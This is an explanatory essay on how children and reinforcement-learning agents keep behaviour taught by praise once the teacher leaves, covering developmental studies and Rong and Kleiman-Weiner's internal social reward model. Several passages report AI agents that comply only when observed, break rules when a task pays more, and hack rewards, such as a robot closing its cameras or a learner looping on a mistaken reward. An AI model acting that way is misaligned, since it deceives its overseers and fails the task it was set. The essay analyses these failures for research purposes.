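# Learning Values from Social Feedback in Reinforcement Learning Agents

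## What happens to taught behaviour when the teacher leaves

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, by rewarding some of its actions and leaving it to work out by trial and error which actions earn the most. The reward can come from another agent who approves or disapproves, much as it does for a child. For example, a father tells his daughter she is kind each time she hands a toy to a friend, and within a week she is sharing often. Once he leaves the room, sharing still means giving up the toy but no longer earns praise, which raises the question of why she would keep doing it.

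Real children sometimes do and sometimes don't. Barton (1977), in *The Development, Durability, and Generalizability of Sharing in Preschool Children*, followed 32 children, roughly three to five years old, at a university preschool in Utah. Student experimenters taught 24 of them to share, over eight sessions, using instructions, demonstrations, rehearsal, prompts and praise. Eight children learned to hand toys over or use them together, eight learned to ask for toys and offer them in words, and eight learned both. The remaining eight had no training. Then the praise stopped. Observers recorded how often the children physically shared toys, as a percentage of the short intervals in which they watched each child:

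| Group | Before training | During training | After praise stopped | Four weeks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught to hand toys over | 10% | 51% | 25% | 22% |
| Taught to ask and offer in words | 11% | 38% | 33% | 39% |
| Taught both | 6% | 48% | 41% | 41% |
| No training | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The children who had learned to hand toys over lost about half of their sharing once the adults stopped praising it. Those who had learned to ask and offer kept nearly all of their sharing, which is odd, because the adults had praised them for the words. Their asking and offering rose from 0.4% of intervals before training to 8% during it, and fell back to 0.4% by the follow-up. The groups were small, and the praise came together with prompts and rehearsal, so we can't tell from Barton's data what praise does alone. Still, sharing held up quite differently in each group after the adults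 withdrew the same praise.

### Reward, expected return and values

The daughter is the *learner*, meaning the agent, child or program whose behaviour the feedback shapes. Her father is the *caregiver*, a term that also covers trainers, people who rate a chatbot's answers, and simulated parents. *Social feedback* includes praise, correction, demonstration, explanation and sanctions (visible acts of disapproval when somebody breaks a norm). *Social reward* is social feedback turned into a number for the learner to increase. *Environmental reward*, such as a point scored or a battery recharged, comes from the task or the surroundings.

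In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation as the learner perceives it, for example that the friend has no toy and the father is watching. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, such as sharing or keeping a toy. The *reward function* determines how much reward each situation or action gives, and the *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Training changes the policy but normally leaves the reward function as the designer wrote it.

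An action may pay off only several steps later, so the learner tries to maximize a total and not just the next reward. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which makes the total, or return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The learner can't know this total in advance, so it predicts it. The prediction is the *expected return* of a situation or an action.

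Suppose the toys are in the next room, praise for sharing gives a reward of 3, giving up a toy gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the next room earns a reward of 0, but its expected return is 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8, because the walk leads to sharing and sharing leads to praise. Technical papers call this 1.8 the "value" of walking next door. Neither number measures the girl's *values* in the everyday sense, which are what she treats as worth pursuing for its own sake. Other people can judge those only from what she does across situations, such as whether she shares when her father is out, with a child she has never met, or when she has cake instead of toys.

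### How praise wears off

Now put the toys within reach, so that there is only one choice to make. While the father is there, sharing earns 3 − 1 = 2 and keeping the toy earns 0, so she shares. Once he has gone, sharing earns −1. A simple learner corrects its estimate after each attempt by some fraction α of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

With α at 0.5, her estimate for sharing falls from 2 to 0.5 after one attempt without praise, and to −0.25 after the next. Keeping the toy now has the higher estimate, so she stops sharing. If she still shares now and then, the estimate for sharing falls towards its true value of −1. Losing a trained behaviour once its reward stops is called *unlearning*, or extinction in psychology.

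How fast the behaviour fades depends on how the learner weighs old experience. With α at 0.1, the same girl shares eleven times without praise before her estimate drops below zero. If she averages all her experience equally, it takes more than 200 unpraised acts to outweigh 100 praised ones. So a child or a program can go on behaving well for quite a while just because the estimate changes slowly.

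In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) derive a similar result for AI agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agents first learn in an environment where humans sometimes reward finishing the task and sometimes reward following the rule, then move to a closed training environment that rewards only the task. If the agents keep count of all their experience, deeper early training takes proportionally more task-only training to reverse. Early training is easier to reverse when memory is limited, and agents can break the rule before they favour the task overall. The proofs apply to an idealized learner, but experiments with small neural networks also suggest that memory matters.

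The father's presence is part of the state, so a learner that can detect it can share the toy when he is watching and keep it when he isn't, without unlearning anything. *Norms at a Price* (2026) turns this into a general objection to teaching AI systems norms through reward. It argues that compliance lasts only while complying earns the most reward, and that training can't distinguish an agent that always complies from one that complies only where somebody would notice a violation.

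According to *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), reward learning predicts that behaviour which depends on social reward will die out quickly once the reward stops. The paper takes it as clear that this does not happen in humans. That claim is a bit strong, since some of Barton's preschoolers did lose much of what they had learned. But other effects last. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a mentoring programme in middle childhood whose participants were still more prosocial (readier to help and share) than a control group two years later. Slow updating of reward estimates seems a poor explanation for an effect that lasts that long.

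### Three reasons why behaviour persists

The behaviour may be a *habit*, meaning that the learner's policy no longer adjusts to what the act brings, so the act continues after its payoff has gone. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the usual laboratory test. An animal learns to work for a food, and researchers then make that food worthless to it, for instance by pairing it with a toxin. Afterwards they let the animal perform the action with no food on offer. If it carries on as before, they conclude that it is acting from habit. Many studies find no habit even after extensive training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after they had filled up on the drink it produced, so they had still been working for the drink. The daughter's frequent sharing therefore doesn't show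 that it has become automatic; somebody would have to test that. Software can have habits of a purer kind, because engineers can switch training off, leaving a program with a frozen policy that repeats what it learned whether or not anyone rewards it.

Or the learner may *believe* that the act leads to something else it wants, while its reward function stays the same. The girl might share because she expects her friend to lend her a doll in return, or her father to hear about it at dinner. Praise can create such beliefs because it carries information about which acts are good, and Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social Is Special* that praise works best when the learner treats it as information. The behaviour lasts as long as the belief does. If the doll never comes and her father never hears, the sharing should fade.

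The remaining possibility is a *changed reward function*, in which sharing, or the friend's pleasure in it, has become rewarding to the girl in itself. If the friend's pleasure is worth 2 to her, sharing earns 2 − 1 = 1 even when her father is away. Further learning now sustains the behaviour instead of wearing it down as before. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes such a change in people, whose internalized norms can become goals in themselves and motivate action regardless of other payoffs and sanctions. It adds that this reduces flexibility, since people find these norms extremely hard to change later. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner build a version of this into a program, using a network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward and supplies the predicted reward when the caregiver is absent.

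Watching the girl spend an afternoon at a stranger's house, with a cake but no toys, would help to tell these apart. If she has only a habit of handing over toys, nothing there will trigger it. If she believes that sharing her dolls brings favours in return and praise at dinner, that belief gives her a reason to share the cake only if she thinks this child will also return the favour or her father will hear about it. If other children's pleasure has become rewarding to her, she has a reason to share the cake and to find other ways of pleasing her host that her father never thought to praise. Only in this last case has she acquired a new value in the strict sense.

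*Internalization* is a looser term for the process by which a learner comes to maintain, on its own, behaviour that a caregiver's feedback first maintained. A habit, a belief or a changed reward function could each produce it. *How we learn social norms* proposes a similar list for people who join a group. They may absorb a new norm into their personal values, store it as what the majority does, or keep it as a default for uncertain situations. The personal value is close to a changed reward function, and the default is close to a habit. Following the majority looks more like a belief, at least in someone who conforms in order to belong.

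Barton's group that learned to ask and offer is hard to classify. Their trained phrases disappeared, as unlearning predicts, but they handed over materials more often in an art session where nobody had trained them, in another room with another adult. They did so in 3% of intervals before training and 10% at the follow-up. A narrow habit would be unlikely to carry over to such a different setting. They may have learned that playing together is more fun, which would be a belief about an old reward, or they may have come to like sharing, and the counts are consistent with both.

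### Learning values or writing them down

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's main argument against avoiding this problem with a hand-written reward function is that people differ so much in what they find rewarding. Spicy food is painful to people in some places, while people elsewhere find food bland without spice. People pursue money, knowledge, fame or a place in the afterlife. Some put their family first, while others try to be impartial. Curiosity can be a virtue to encourage in children or a vice to suppress. This variation suggests that people learn much of what they find rewarding, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think it unlikely that differences in physical surroundings alone could explain it.

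Sharing fits the pattern. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews studies in which young children tend to start out markedly selfish, with wide variation within and across cultures. It concludes that their prosocial behaviour develops through exposure to norms, which also differ from place to place. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that differences between societies in children's generosity begin to grow at about age seven to ten. That timing is consistent with learning, though differences that appear late could have other causes.

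Many goals also have no natural score. People play the same video game to score the most points, finish fastest, explore every corner, or invent their own game inside it. A designer who rewards points has already chosen one of these goals, and activities outside games often have no points.

In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent with handwritten, fixed weights on task and conduct will break a rule if the task becomes valuable enough, even where humans never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from experience in each situation ends up with the trade-offs its environment rewards, so it will learn bad conduct just as well if that environment is badly designed or manipulated. Brennan and colleagues also see a place for built-in prohibitions, chiefly where a single violation could end an agent's deployment. Later training can't undo these prohibitions, which also means that experience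 can't correct a mistaken one.

Any reward signal, learned or handwritten, can fail to measure what its designers intended. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the signal but fails at what the signal was meant to measure. This is close to the definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a standard example, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras.

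Praise works as a reward only if the learner already wants praise or something that comes with it. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports an earlier study of six preschoolers, some with a diagnosis of autism or developmental delay, in which praise was an effective reward for two. When the researchers tried four of the children on a new task, praise was effective for none of them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that acquiring values takes some innate motivation, and they assume in their model that the learner finds social reward rewarding.

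It is less clear what the inborn part has to be. The simulated infants in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) had no built-in reward for social contact, only forms of curiosity such as a drive towards novelty or uncertainty. They still engaged their caregiver, because the caregiver responded to them and made things happen that they would rarely have seen otherwise. Curiosity may therefore be enough to bring a learner to its teacher, but the simulation did not test whether it is enough to make the teacher's approval matter.

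Finding out what a child, a robot or a language model has learned from its teacher means asking what signal the teacher gave, how the learner interpreted it, what remained once the signal was gone, and what carried over to new situations.

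## Children rewarded, praised and shown how to behave

Barton's preschoolers received praise, prompts and rehearsal all at once. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested responses separately. They gave 36 German toddlers different responses to the same helpful act, then stopped responding altogether.

An adult sat at a desk and kept dropping things, such as a marker or a clothespin. She reached for each object and made sounds of effort, and the child had up to 30 seconds to pick it up and hand it over. For 12 of the children, she held out a toy cube as she reached and said they would get it for helping. The children wanted the cubes because they could drop them down a tube into a "jingle machine", which had a xylophone inside, according to Warneken and Tomasello's supplementary material. The adult thanked another 12 by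 name and told them that what they had done was really nice. She took the object from the remaining 12 and carried on without speaking.

After a child had helped five times, the cubes and the thanks stopped. The child then had nine more chances to help, but there was now a musical toy in the opposite corner, so helping usually meant leaving a game. Children who had received no response earlier helped on 89% of these trials. Those who had been thanked helped on 81%, which was not significantly different, and those who had been given cubes helped on 53%.

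Unlearning alone can't explain that last figure. Suppose helping itself is worth 1 to a toddler and a cube is worth 2. A simple reward learner who gets cubes comes to estimate helping at 3, and when the cubes stop, the estimate falls back towards 1 but not below it. The estimate for children who got nothing stays at 1, so the children who got cubes should have helped at least as often, but they helped much less.

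The praise result is less informative than it looks. Warneken and Tomasello expected praise to sustain helping or even increase it, but the unpraised children were already at 89%, which left little room for an increase. They also selected children who were keen to begin with. Another 18 children came to the laboratory but never reached the required five acts of help: eight wouldn't leave their parent, five moved around freely but never helped, and five helped too rarely. So the experiment tested how well children maintained a behaviour they already had. The children in Barton's study rarely shared before their lessons, so they were closer to a program that starts with no tendency to do what its caregiver wants. Warneken and Tomasello accept that material rewards might do some good when a child's inclination to help is very low.

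Some researchers conclude that toddlers' helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning that the act is rewarding in itself. Other findings also support this view. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and children of 25 and 28 months will fix a problem for an adult who hasn't noticed it. But these toddlers may have been thanked often at home. The parents in *Happily Unhelpful* ranked praise among the main things that motivate their children to help, and they used it even with the youngest. One mother praised her 23-month-old son for helping even though his efforts were usually no use. Some of the helping that looks inborn at 20 months could therefore result from earlier approval.

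### When a reward weakens the motive

Psychologists call this kind of drop the *overjustification effect*. The classic demonstration is a 1973 experiment by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett with 51 nursery school children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing. Some agreed to draw in order to win a certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest drew without getting one. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had drawn to win one spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had been surprised with one and 17% for those who had received none. Receiving a certificate reduced children's later drawing only when they had drawn in order to get it.

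One explanation is that the child looks back at her own behaviour and concludes that she was helping for the prize. Another is that she experiences the prize as a bribe and resents the pressure. Both would be mentally demanding for a 20-month-old, and Warneken and Tomasello suggest something simpler, that the child comes to see an activity she used to do for its own sake as only a means to something better. This could be just a belief ("helping is how you get cubes"), in which case her interest should recover as she gets used to helping without them. Or helping itself may have become less attractive, which would mean that her reward function has changed for the worse. Nine trials in a single session are too few to tell which has happened.

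Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested whether the effect extends to sharing, which requires a greater sacrifice from a child than picking up a pen. In their first study, 48 children worked with a hand puppet to pull marbles out of an apparatus that always delivered three to the child and one to the puppet. When a child gave the puppet a marble to even the split, the puppet responded, depending on the child's group, with a small present it had promised in advance, enthusiastic praise, or no particular response. After the presents and praise stopped, children who had received presents shared significantly less often than those in either of the other groups.

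Presents also made children less likely to share in situations where nobody had ever offered one. When an experimenter handed out dice unequally, few children in any group shared, and none of those who had received presents did. At the end each child got six stickers and could give some to the puppet. Five of the 16 children who had received presents kept all six, compared with one of the 16 who had received praise and none of the rest.

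Children might have been retaliating against the puppet for becoming stingy, since it announced that it would give no more presents while a box of them stood in plain view. Ulber and colleagues therefore ran a second study with another 48 children, in which the experimenter responded to the sharing instead of the puppet, and they report that retaliation did not explain the effect. They had included the announcement because children in pilot tests waited when they weren't sure whether a present was coming. Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers heard no such announcement, so some of the times they didn't help, they may also have been waiting for a reward.

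Researchers have argued bitterly over how general the effect is. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm to intrinsic motivation overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments, in which expected tangible rewards reliably reduced how much people chose to do the activity afterwards. Much of the disagreement was about dull tasks. Deci and colleagues objected that including them hides the damage, because people have no intrinsic interest in a dull task for a reward to undermine. Cameron and Pierce, with Banko, replied in 2001 that dull tasks belonged in the analysis, because teachers mostly reward children for things they would rather not do, and rewards can increase interest in those things. Both sides accept that harm can occur when someone already enjoys an activity and expects a prize just for doing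 it, which describes the toddlers and their cubes fairly well. Deci and colleagues also found that praise tended to increase later interest, though less so in children than in college students.

Newer work hasn't settled how far the result extends to older children. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping when the rewards ended. That is a lenient test, since the loss in the original experiment was in how often toddlers helped, and only two of the 36 stopped completely, both from the cube group.

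*Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues that seems to contradict these findings, because more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get a reward for it. The article attributes the difference to timing, since Guttmann's children heard about the reward beforehand, while the others helped first and were rewarded afterwards. That can't be right, because the toddlers saw the cube before they helped and the three-year-olds heard the promise before they shared. A more likely reason is that Guttmann's team measured helping while the reward was still on offer, and a reward can increase a behaviour while it is available but reduce it afterwards.

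### Copying an adult's moral judgments

Adults also teach by example, which worked in one well-known experiment where praise failed. The experiment used pairs of stories in the style of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In one pair, John opens a door, not knowing there is a tray behind it, and breaks fifteen cups. Henry breaks one cup while trying to get at some jam when his mother is out. Asked who is naughtier, children up to about eight tend to pick John, because he did more damage. Older children tend to pick Henry, because of what he was trying to do. Piaget thought that children take years to move from judging by damage to judging by intention, as they learn to cooperate with one another.

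Bandura and McDonald (1963) changed children's answers to moral judgment stories in one sitting. *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* (Utech, 1971) describes the experiment in detail. The researchers used twelve test stories to identify 48 children who mostly judged by intention and 36 who mostly judged by damage. For some of the children, an experimenter then read new stories in turn to the child and to a woman who always gave the kind of answer the child had not favoured. The experimenter approved the woman's answers and, for some of these children, also approved their own answers when they switched. Other children got approval for switching but had no woman to copy.

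Immediately afterwards, a different experimenter took each child to another room and read more stories. The children who had heard the woman kept judging the way she did, and those who had also received approval had changed no more than those who hadn't. The children who had received only approval did not change significantly.

This may be partly because praise can only strengthen answers a learner already gives. Cowan and colleagues (1969) pointed out that Bandura and McDonald's children at first gave only about 20% of their answers in the new direction, so the experimenter had few chances to approve. The woman gave an example of the new answer every time.

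Cowan and colleagues criticised the experiment and reran it with some children who had firmer initial views. They also asked the children for their reasons and waited two weeks before retesting some of them. Their results were nearly the same. But the original experiment had combined several factors, since the woman named the naughtier child, explained why and received approval. Dworkin (1968) varied these factors with girls who judged by damage, and found that they moved furthest towards judging by intention when the woman explained her choice. The change was still there three weeks later.

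Utech then studied 100 children between six and ten at Lutheran schools in Chicago. Half judged by damage and half by intention, and Utech tried to shift each group toward the other's way of judging. The woman's example again changed both groups' judgments, and the experimenter's approval of her answers had no additional effect, either at the time or three weeks later. Hearing the woman's reasons made the children who had judged by damage more likely to adopt her judgments, but it did not make those who had judged by intention more likely to copy the cruder judgment by damage.

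So children can copy a worse standard as well as a better one, and giving them reasons seems to work only when the reasons persuade them. But all of these results concern what children say about John and Henry. A child who has worked out which answer adults want could give it in another room, to another adult, three weeks later, and still treat her own friends as before. Utech called for research on how such judgments relate to behaviour.

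### Telling children what kind of person they are

Grusec and Redler (1980) studied behaviour in an experiment where children won marbles in a game and gave some to poor children. According to Adam Grant, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, the experimenter then praised some children by saying that giving their marbles was good, a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others, "you're the kind of person who likes to help others whenever you can."

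Ulber and colleagues report that children later donated more after being praised for sharing or told they were helpful people than after no praise. The two kinds of praise had different effects when the children had a chance to be generous in another way. Grusec recalled in Learning for Justice's *Learning to Be "Good"* that children who had been told they were helpful people brought in a lot more for a canned food drive than those praised for sharing. Praise for sharing marbles seems to have taught children about that act, while a description of themselves as helpful could also apply to donating food.

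Age seems to matter, though accounts differ on how. Barrows Elementary (2014), summarizing Grant's advice, puts the best age for praising character at around eight, because younger children don't yet have a stable sense of self, and adds that the two kinds of praise work equally well by ten. Yet Learning for Justice also covers a study in which children aged three to six helped more after adults talked to them about "being a helper" than after talk about "helping". Both findings could be right, because inviting a child to be a helper is different from praising her for having been one. But the invitation seems unlikely to work unless preschoolers have at least some use for an idea of what they are like.

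Children may also draw conclusions about themselves without any praise. In an experiment by Nadia Chernyak, also described by Learning for Justice, some preschoolers chose between keeping a sticker and giving it to a sad puppet. Others would lose the sticker whatever they chose, or had to give it to the puppet. When they all had another chance to share, the children who could have kept the sticker shared more. One interpretation is that a child who gives something up freely learns that she is someone who shares, while a child who follows an order doesn't learn this about herself. The same kind of inference would then explain the overjustification effect, since a child who gives up a marble for a present can conclude that she did it for the present rather than because she is someone who shares.

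Telling a child what she is like also has risks, at least when it concerns her ability. Morris and Zentall (2014), in *High fives motivate*, praised 95 five- and six-year-olds in different ways and then let them fail at something. Children praised for a trait persisted less than those praised for effort or given vague praise like "yea". Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, found that fifth graders praised for ability were more likely to handicap themselves, which gives them an excuse if they fail. Whether telling a child "you are a helpful person" carries the same risk is unclear. Grant expects the opposite, that a child who thinks of herself as a helper and fails to help will want to put it right.

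Even plain praise for an act may convey more than approval. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* reports that people infer from praise that an act was neither common nor required. This suggests that a child praised for a moral act might decide it was optional. For example, a father who calls his daughter kind whenever she shares a toy may be telling her that most children wouldn't share.

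### Hearing the message and accepting it

By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists were losing faith in the idea that parents shape children simply by rewarding and punishing them. Maccoby (1992), in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children*, lists research on modelling and altruism among the work that seriously weakened this idea. In the best-known replacement, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argued that a parent's discipline leads to internalization in two steps. The child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

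The first step, understanding what the parent means, depends on things like whether the parent is clear and consistent, and whether the child is paying attention and old enough to follow. Suppose a girl grabs a toy from her friend and her father snaps at her. He means that grabbing hurts her friend, but she may think that he is in a bad mood, or that she should grab more quietly. She could then do exactly what she thought he wanted without having learned what he meant.

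A child who understands a parent's message may still reject it. According to Grusec and Goodnow, she is more likely to accept it if the parent's response seems fair for what she did and if she wants to please or resemble the parent. It also helps if she feels that the standard is her own and not forced on her. Heavy threats can make the message clear but still fail to persuade her, because they give her an obvious outside reason for behaving well. This is close to the overjustification argument, with punishment in place of rewards.

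The two steps also help explain Utech's results. The children who judged by intention could presumably follow an argument for judging by damage, since most had probably reasoned that way when they were younger, but it didn't convince them. But Grusec and Goodnow proposed their account to organize a large, untidy body of earlier findings, and it is hard to test as a whole. When a child misbehaves after a telling-off, an observer often can't tell whether the child misunderstood it or disagreed with it.

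### Compliance with and without supervision

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, looked for signs of acceptance while the parent was still in the room. She and her colleagues watched mothers ask young children to do a tedious task, usually putting toys away, and to leave some attractive toys alone. Many children complied. Some took up the task as if it were their own and carried on without reminders, which Kochanska called *committed compliance*. Others needed their mothers to keep prompting them and tended to drift off when the prompting stopped, which she called *situational compliance*.

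In 2001 Kochanska, Coy and Murray reported on about a hundred children they had observed at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. At every age the children found it much harder to keep tidying than to leave the forbidden toys alone. When the researchers left the children by themselves, those who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to follow their mothers' rules. Situational compliance had no such link, although a mother who checked only whether the toys were back in the basket would have seen little difference between the two kinds of compliance.

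A child's compliance was fairly stable over the years within each kind of task, but did not carry over from one kind to the other. A toddler who had wholeheartedly accepted "don't touch" could still need constant reminders to tidy up. Fearful children showed more committed compliance, but almost only with "don't touch." That makes it less certain that they had all taken on their mothers' values, since a child may leave a forbidden shelf alone out of nervousness.

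These studies do not show that committed compliance causes good behaviour later, or that any style of parenting causes committed compliance, because the children were not randomly assigned to their mothers. An easy-going temperament may lead a child to cooperate gladly, behave well alone and bring out her mother's warmth. Parents and children also share genes, and twin studies generally find that a shared home explains rather little of the variation in adult personality. Children's behaviour can also affect how their parents treat them. When Grusec observed four-year-olds at home in 1991, those whose parents praised them less for being helpful tended, if anything, to be more helpful. Perhaps praise puts children off, but it is just as likely that parents save their praise for children who need encouragement.

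The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning children at random, but they are short and include few kinds of children. Warneken and Tomasello tested for effects within the same session, and Utech tested for them after three weeks. The toddlers came from one German city, and the three-year-olds from day-care centres in another German town.

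## A simulated caregiver who stops giving rewards

The children in those experiments already had temperaments and histories of parenting that the researchers could not remove. A computer program has neither, so researchers can control everything it experiences and then take away its caregiver at a planned time. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did this with a learner that starts with no inclination to do what its caregiver wants.

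### Adding a caregiver to the reward

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor γ and a rule for which state each action leads to. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add a caregiver by adding two items. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. R_s is her social reward, a single number that is positive for approval and negative for disapproval, and it is available only when P is 1. At each step the learner receives

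U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

and tries to maximize the discounted total of U over time. R_e is the environmental reward, which always counts. R_i is an internal reward that the learner generates for itself. While the caregiver is present, 1 − P is 0, so the last term drops out and the learner gets R_e + R_s. Once she leaves, the middle term drops out and it gets R_e + R_i. An ordinary learner has no internal reward, which leaves it with R_e alone.

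Oddly, the formula counts the internal reward only while the caregiver is away. If she came back and watched in silence, R_s would be 0, and the learner would start to unlearn what it had kept doing alone. By contrast, a girl who had come to like sharing would presumably still like it with her father in the room.

### Why an ordinary learner gives up

The learner is a red arrow on a five-by-five grid, which also contains a green square and three grey obstacles. The program places all of them at random. The learner can turn 90 degrees with no penalty or move forward one square with a penalty of 0.045. When it reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and a new grid appears. The environment itself gives no reward for green squares. An episode lasts 20 steps, so a good learner can sometimes reach more than one green square.

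Suppose the green square is four steps straight ahead. Walking there incurs a penalty of 4 × 0.045 = 0.18, so with the caregiver present the trip earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 before discounting, or about 0.21 with γ at 0.99. Even an eight-step walk between opposite corners earns 0.04 before discounting. Without the caregiver, the four-step trip earns −0.18 and the eight-step trip −0.36, so the learner does best by turning on the spot, which earns 0.

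The learner used proximal policy optimization, a standard method that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, the learner's performance quickly fell to zero, while learners that kept their caregiver continued to improve until they levelled off near the best possible score.

### A network that predicts the caregiver

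Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is to give the learner a second neural network, the *internal social reward model*. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the social rewards it receives and uses them to train this network to predict the reward the caregiver would give for an action in a given state. Training reduces the average squared error, (R_s − R_i)², where R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.1 for a step that earned 0.4, the squared error is 0.09. After the caregiver leaves, the learner uses the network's predictions as its internal reward.

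Most steps earn no social reward, so a network could be right most of the time by always predicting zero. In a trip of four forward steps and two turns, only the last step earns a reward, of 0.4. Always predicting zero would be right five times out of six, but it would teach the learner nothing. The researchers therefore trained the network on batches that balanced rewards of different sizes.

The reward model might also work in new situations sooner than the policy does, because it only has to judge one step at a time, while the policy has to get a whole sequence of actions right. An extra block can change the route, but stepping onto the green square still earns 0.4. If the reward model still works in a new place, the agent can use it to practise there without anyone rewarding it.

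This argument is convincing for green squares, but it depends on the reward being easy to recognize from a single step. Whether handing over a toy was kind, however, depends on whose toy it was and whether the other child wanted it. A child can follow a rule such as "say please" long before she can judge whether someone is being polite. For values like kindness and politeness, the policy might generalize before the reward model does.

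### What lasted and what carried over

After the caregiver left, the learner with the internal reward model reached green squares at the same average rate over ten runs as learners that still had their caregiver.

The researchers then trained learners for 6,000 episodes on grids with one block. They removed the caregiver and let the learners practise for another 6,000 episodes on harder grids with five blocks, using only the internal reward. For comparison, a "frozen" learner stopped learning after the one-block grids, and an "oracle" practised on the five-block grids with the caregiver's real rewards. The researchers scored each learner on 100 new episodes by the total reward it would have received with the caregiver present.

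The learner with the internal reward scored significantly higher than the frozen one (p < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.32). On hand-designed five-block grids, it again beat the frozen learner (p < 0.001, t = −3.66) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.27, t = 1.12). The exception was a four-room layout, which all the learners handled about as well as possible. An earlier version of the paper found the same pattern on the designed grids with five runs, half as many as in the later version.

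Ten runs are too few to conclude that the internal reward is as good as the caregiver's, since a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. The frozen learner also had no practice on five-block grids, while the learner it was compared with had 6,000 episodes. The comparison therefore shows that the internal reward was accurate enough to practise with, which is what the researchers needed to show. But they changed only the obstacles, not the goal. A harder test would take a learner praised for reaching green squares, put it in a grid that had none, and see whether it could work out what its caregiver would want.

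### When the internal reward is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained the reward model on only one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. It had learned to move in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

A small mistake can cause this. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.05 whenever the learner turns left in one corner. That is an eighth of the caregiver's real reward, but the learner can keep turning indefinitely without a penalty. Spinning in that corner for 20 steps earns 1.0, while reaching two green squares, each four steps away, earns 0.44. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in reward. The green square can't be exploited this way, because reaching it replaces the grid.

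The decline is also a case of reward hacking, which is hard to predict from the model's average error. A model can be accurate on nearly every step and still overestimate the reward for a few, and a learner that maximizes reward will tend to find those steps and repeat them. If the caregiver were still present, she would correct the mistake by giving no reward for spinning.

### Moving a boulder for someone else

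In the last experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping. A second player, a green arrow, had the green square as its goal, but a boulder blocked the only path. The learner could pick up the boulder and put it down somewhere else. The green player headed for its goal whenever it could find a path and otherwise stayed still. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the green player reached the square.

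The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. A learner without an internal reward soon stopped helping, while one with an internal reward kept helping in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they act altruistically.

I would be careful with that comparison, since the green player always wanted to reach the green square. A learner that cared about what the other player wanted would have behaved just like one that had learned to get a green arrow onto a green square. Adding a player who wanted to go somewhere else could have distinguished the two. The researchers point out that rewarding the learner for moving the boulder would have taught it that moving boulders was the goal, a problem that also arises when people train virtual dogs.

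### When to leave the caregiver

The paper also proposes a rule for when a learner is ready for independence. Let n be the amount of social feedback it has received, B(n) the benefit of the reward model it has built from that feedback, and C(n) the cost of providing the feedback, including the caregiver's effort and the delay before the learner becomes productive. The learner is ready when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

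or in other words, when one more piece of feedback would cost more than it is worth.

For example, suppose that a learner will lose 100 points over its lifetime to mistakes in the reward model if it leaves after 1,000 rewards, 10 points if it leaves after 2,000 and 1 point if it leaves after 4,000. Suppose also that providing every 1,000 rewards uses 20 points. Staying from 1,000 to 2,000 rewards saves 90 points and uses 20, so the learner should stay. Staying from 2,000 to 4,000 saves only another 9 and uses 40, so it should leave before then.

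These invented losses shrink tenfold with each doubling of feedback, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report the model's error did. But the researchers also call the error an exponential function of the number of rewards, which would mean that each additional 1,000 rewards cut it by the same factor. With that different curve, the best time to leave could change.

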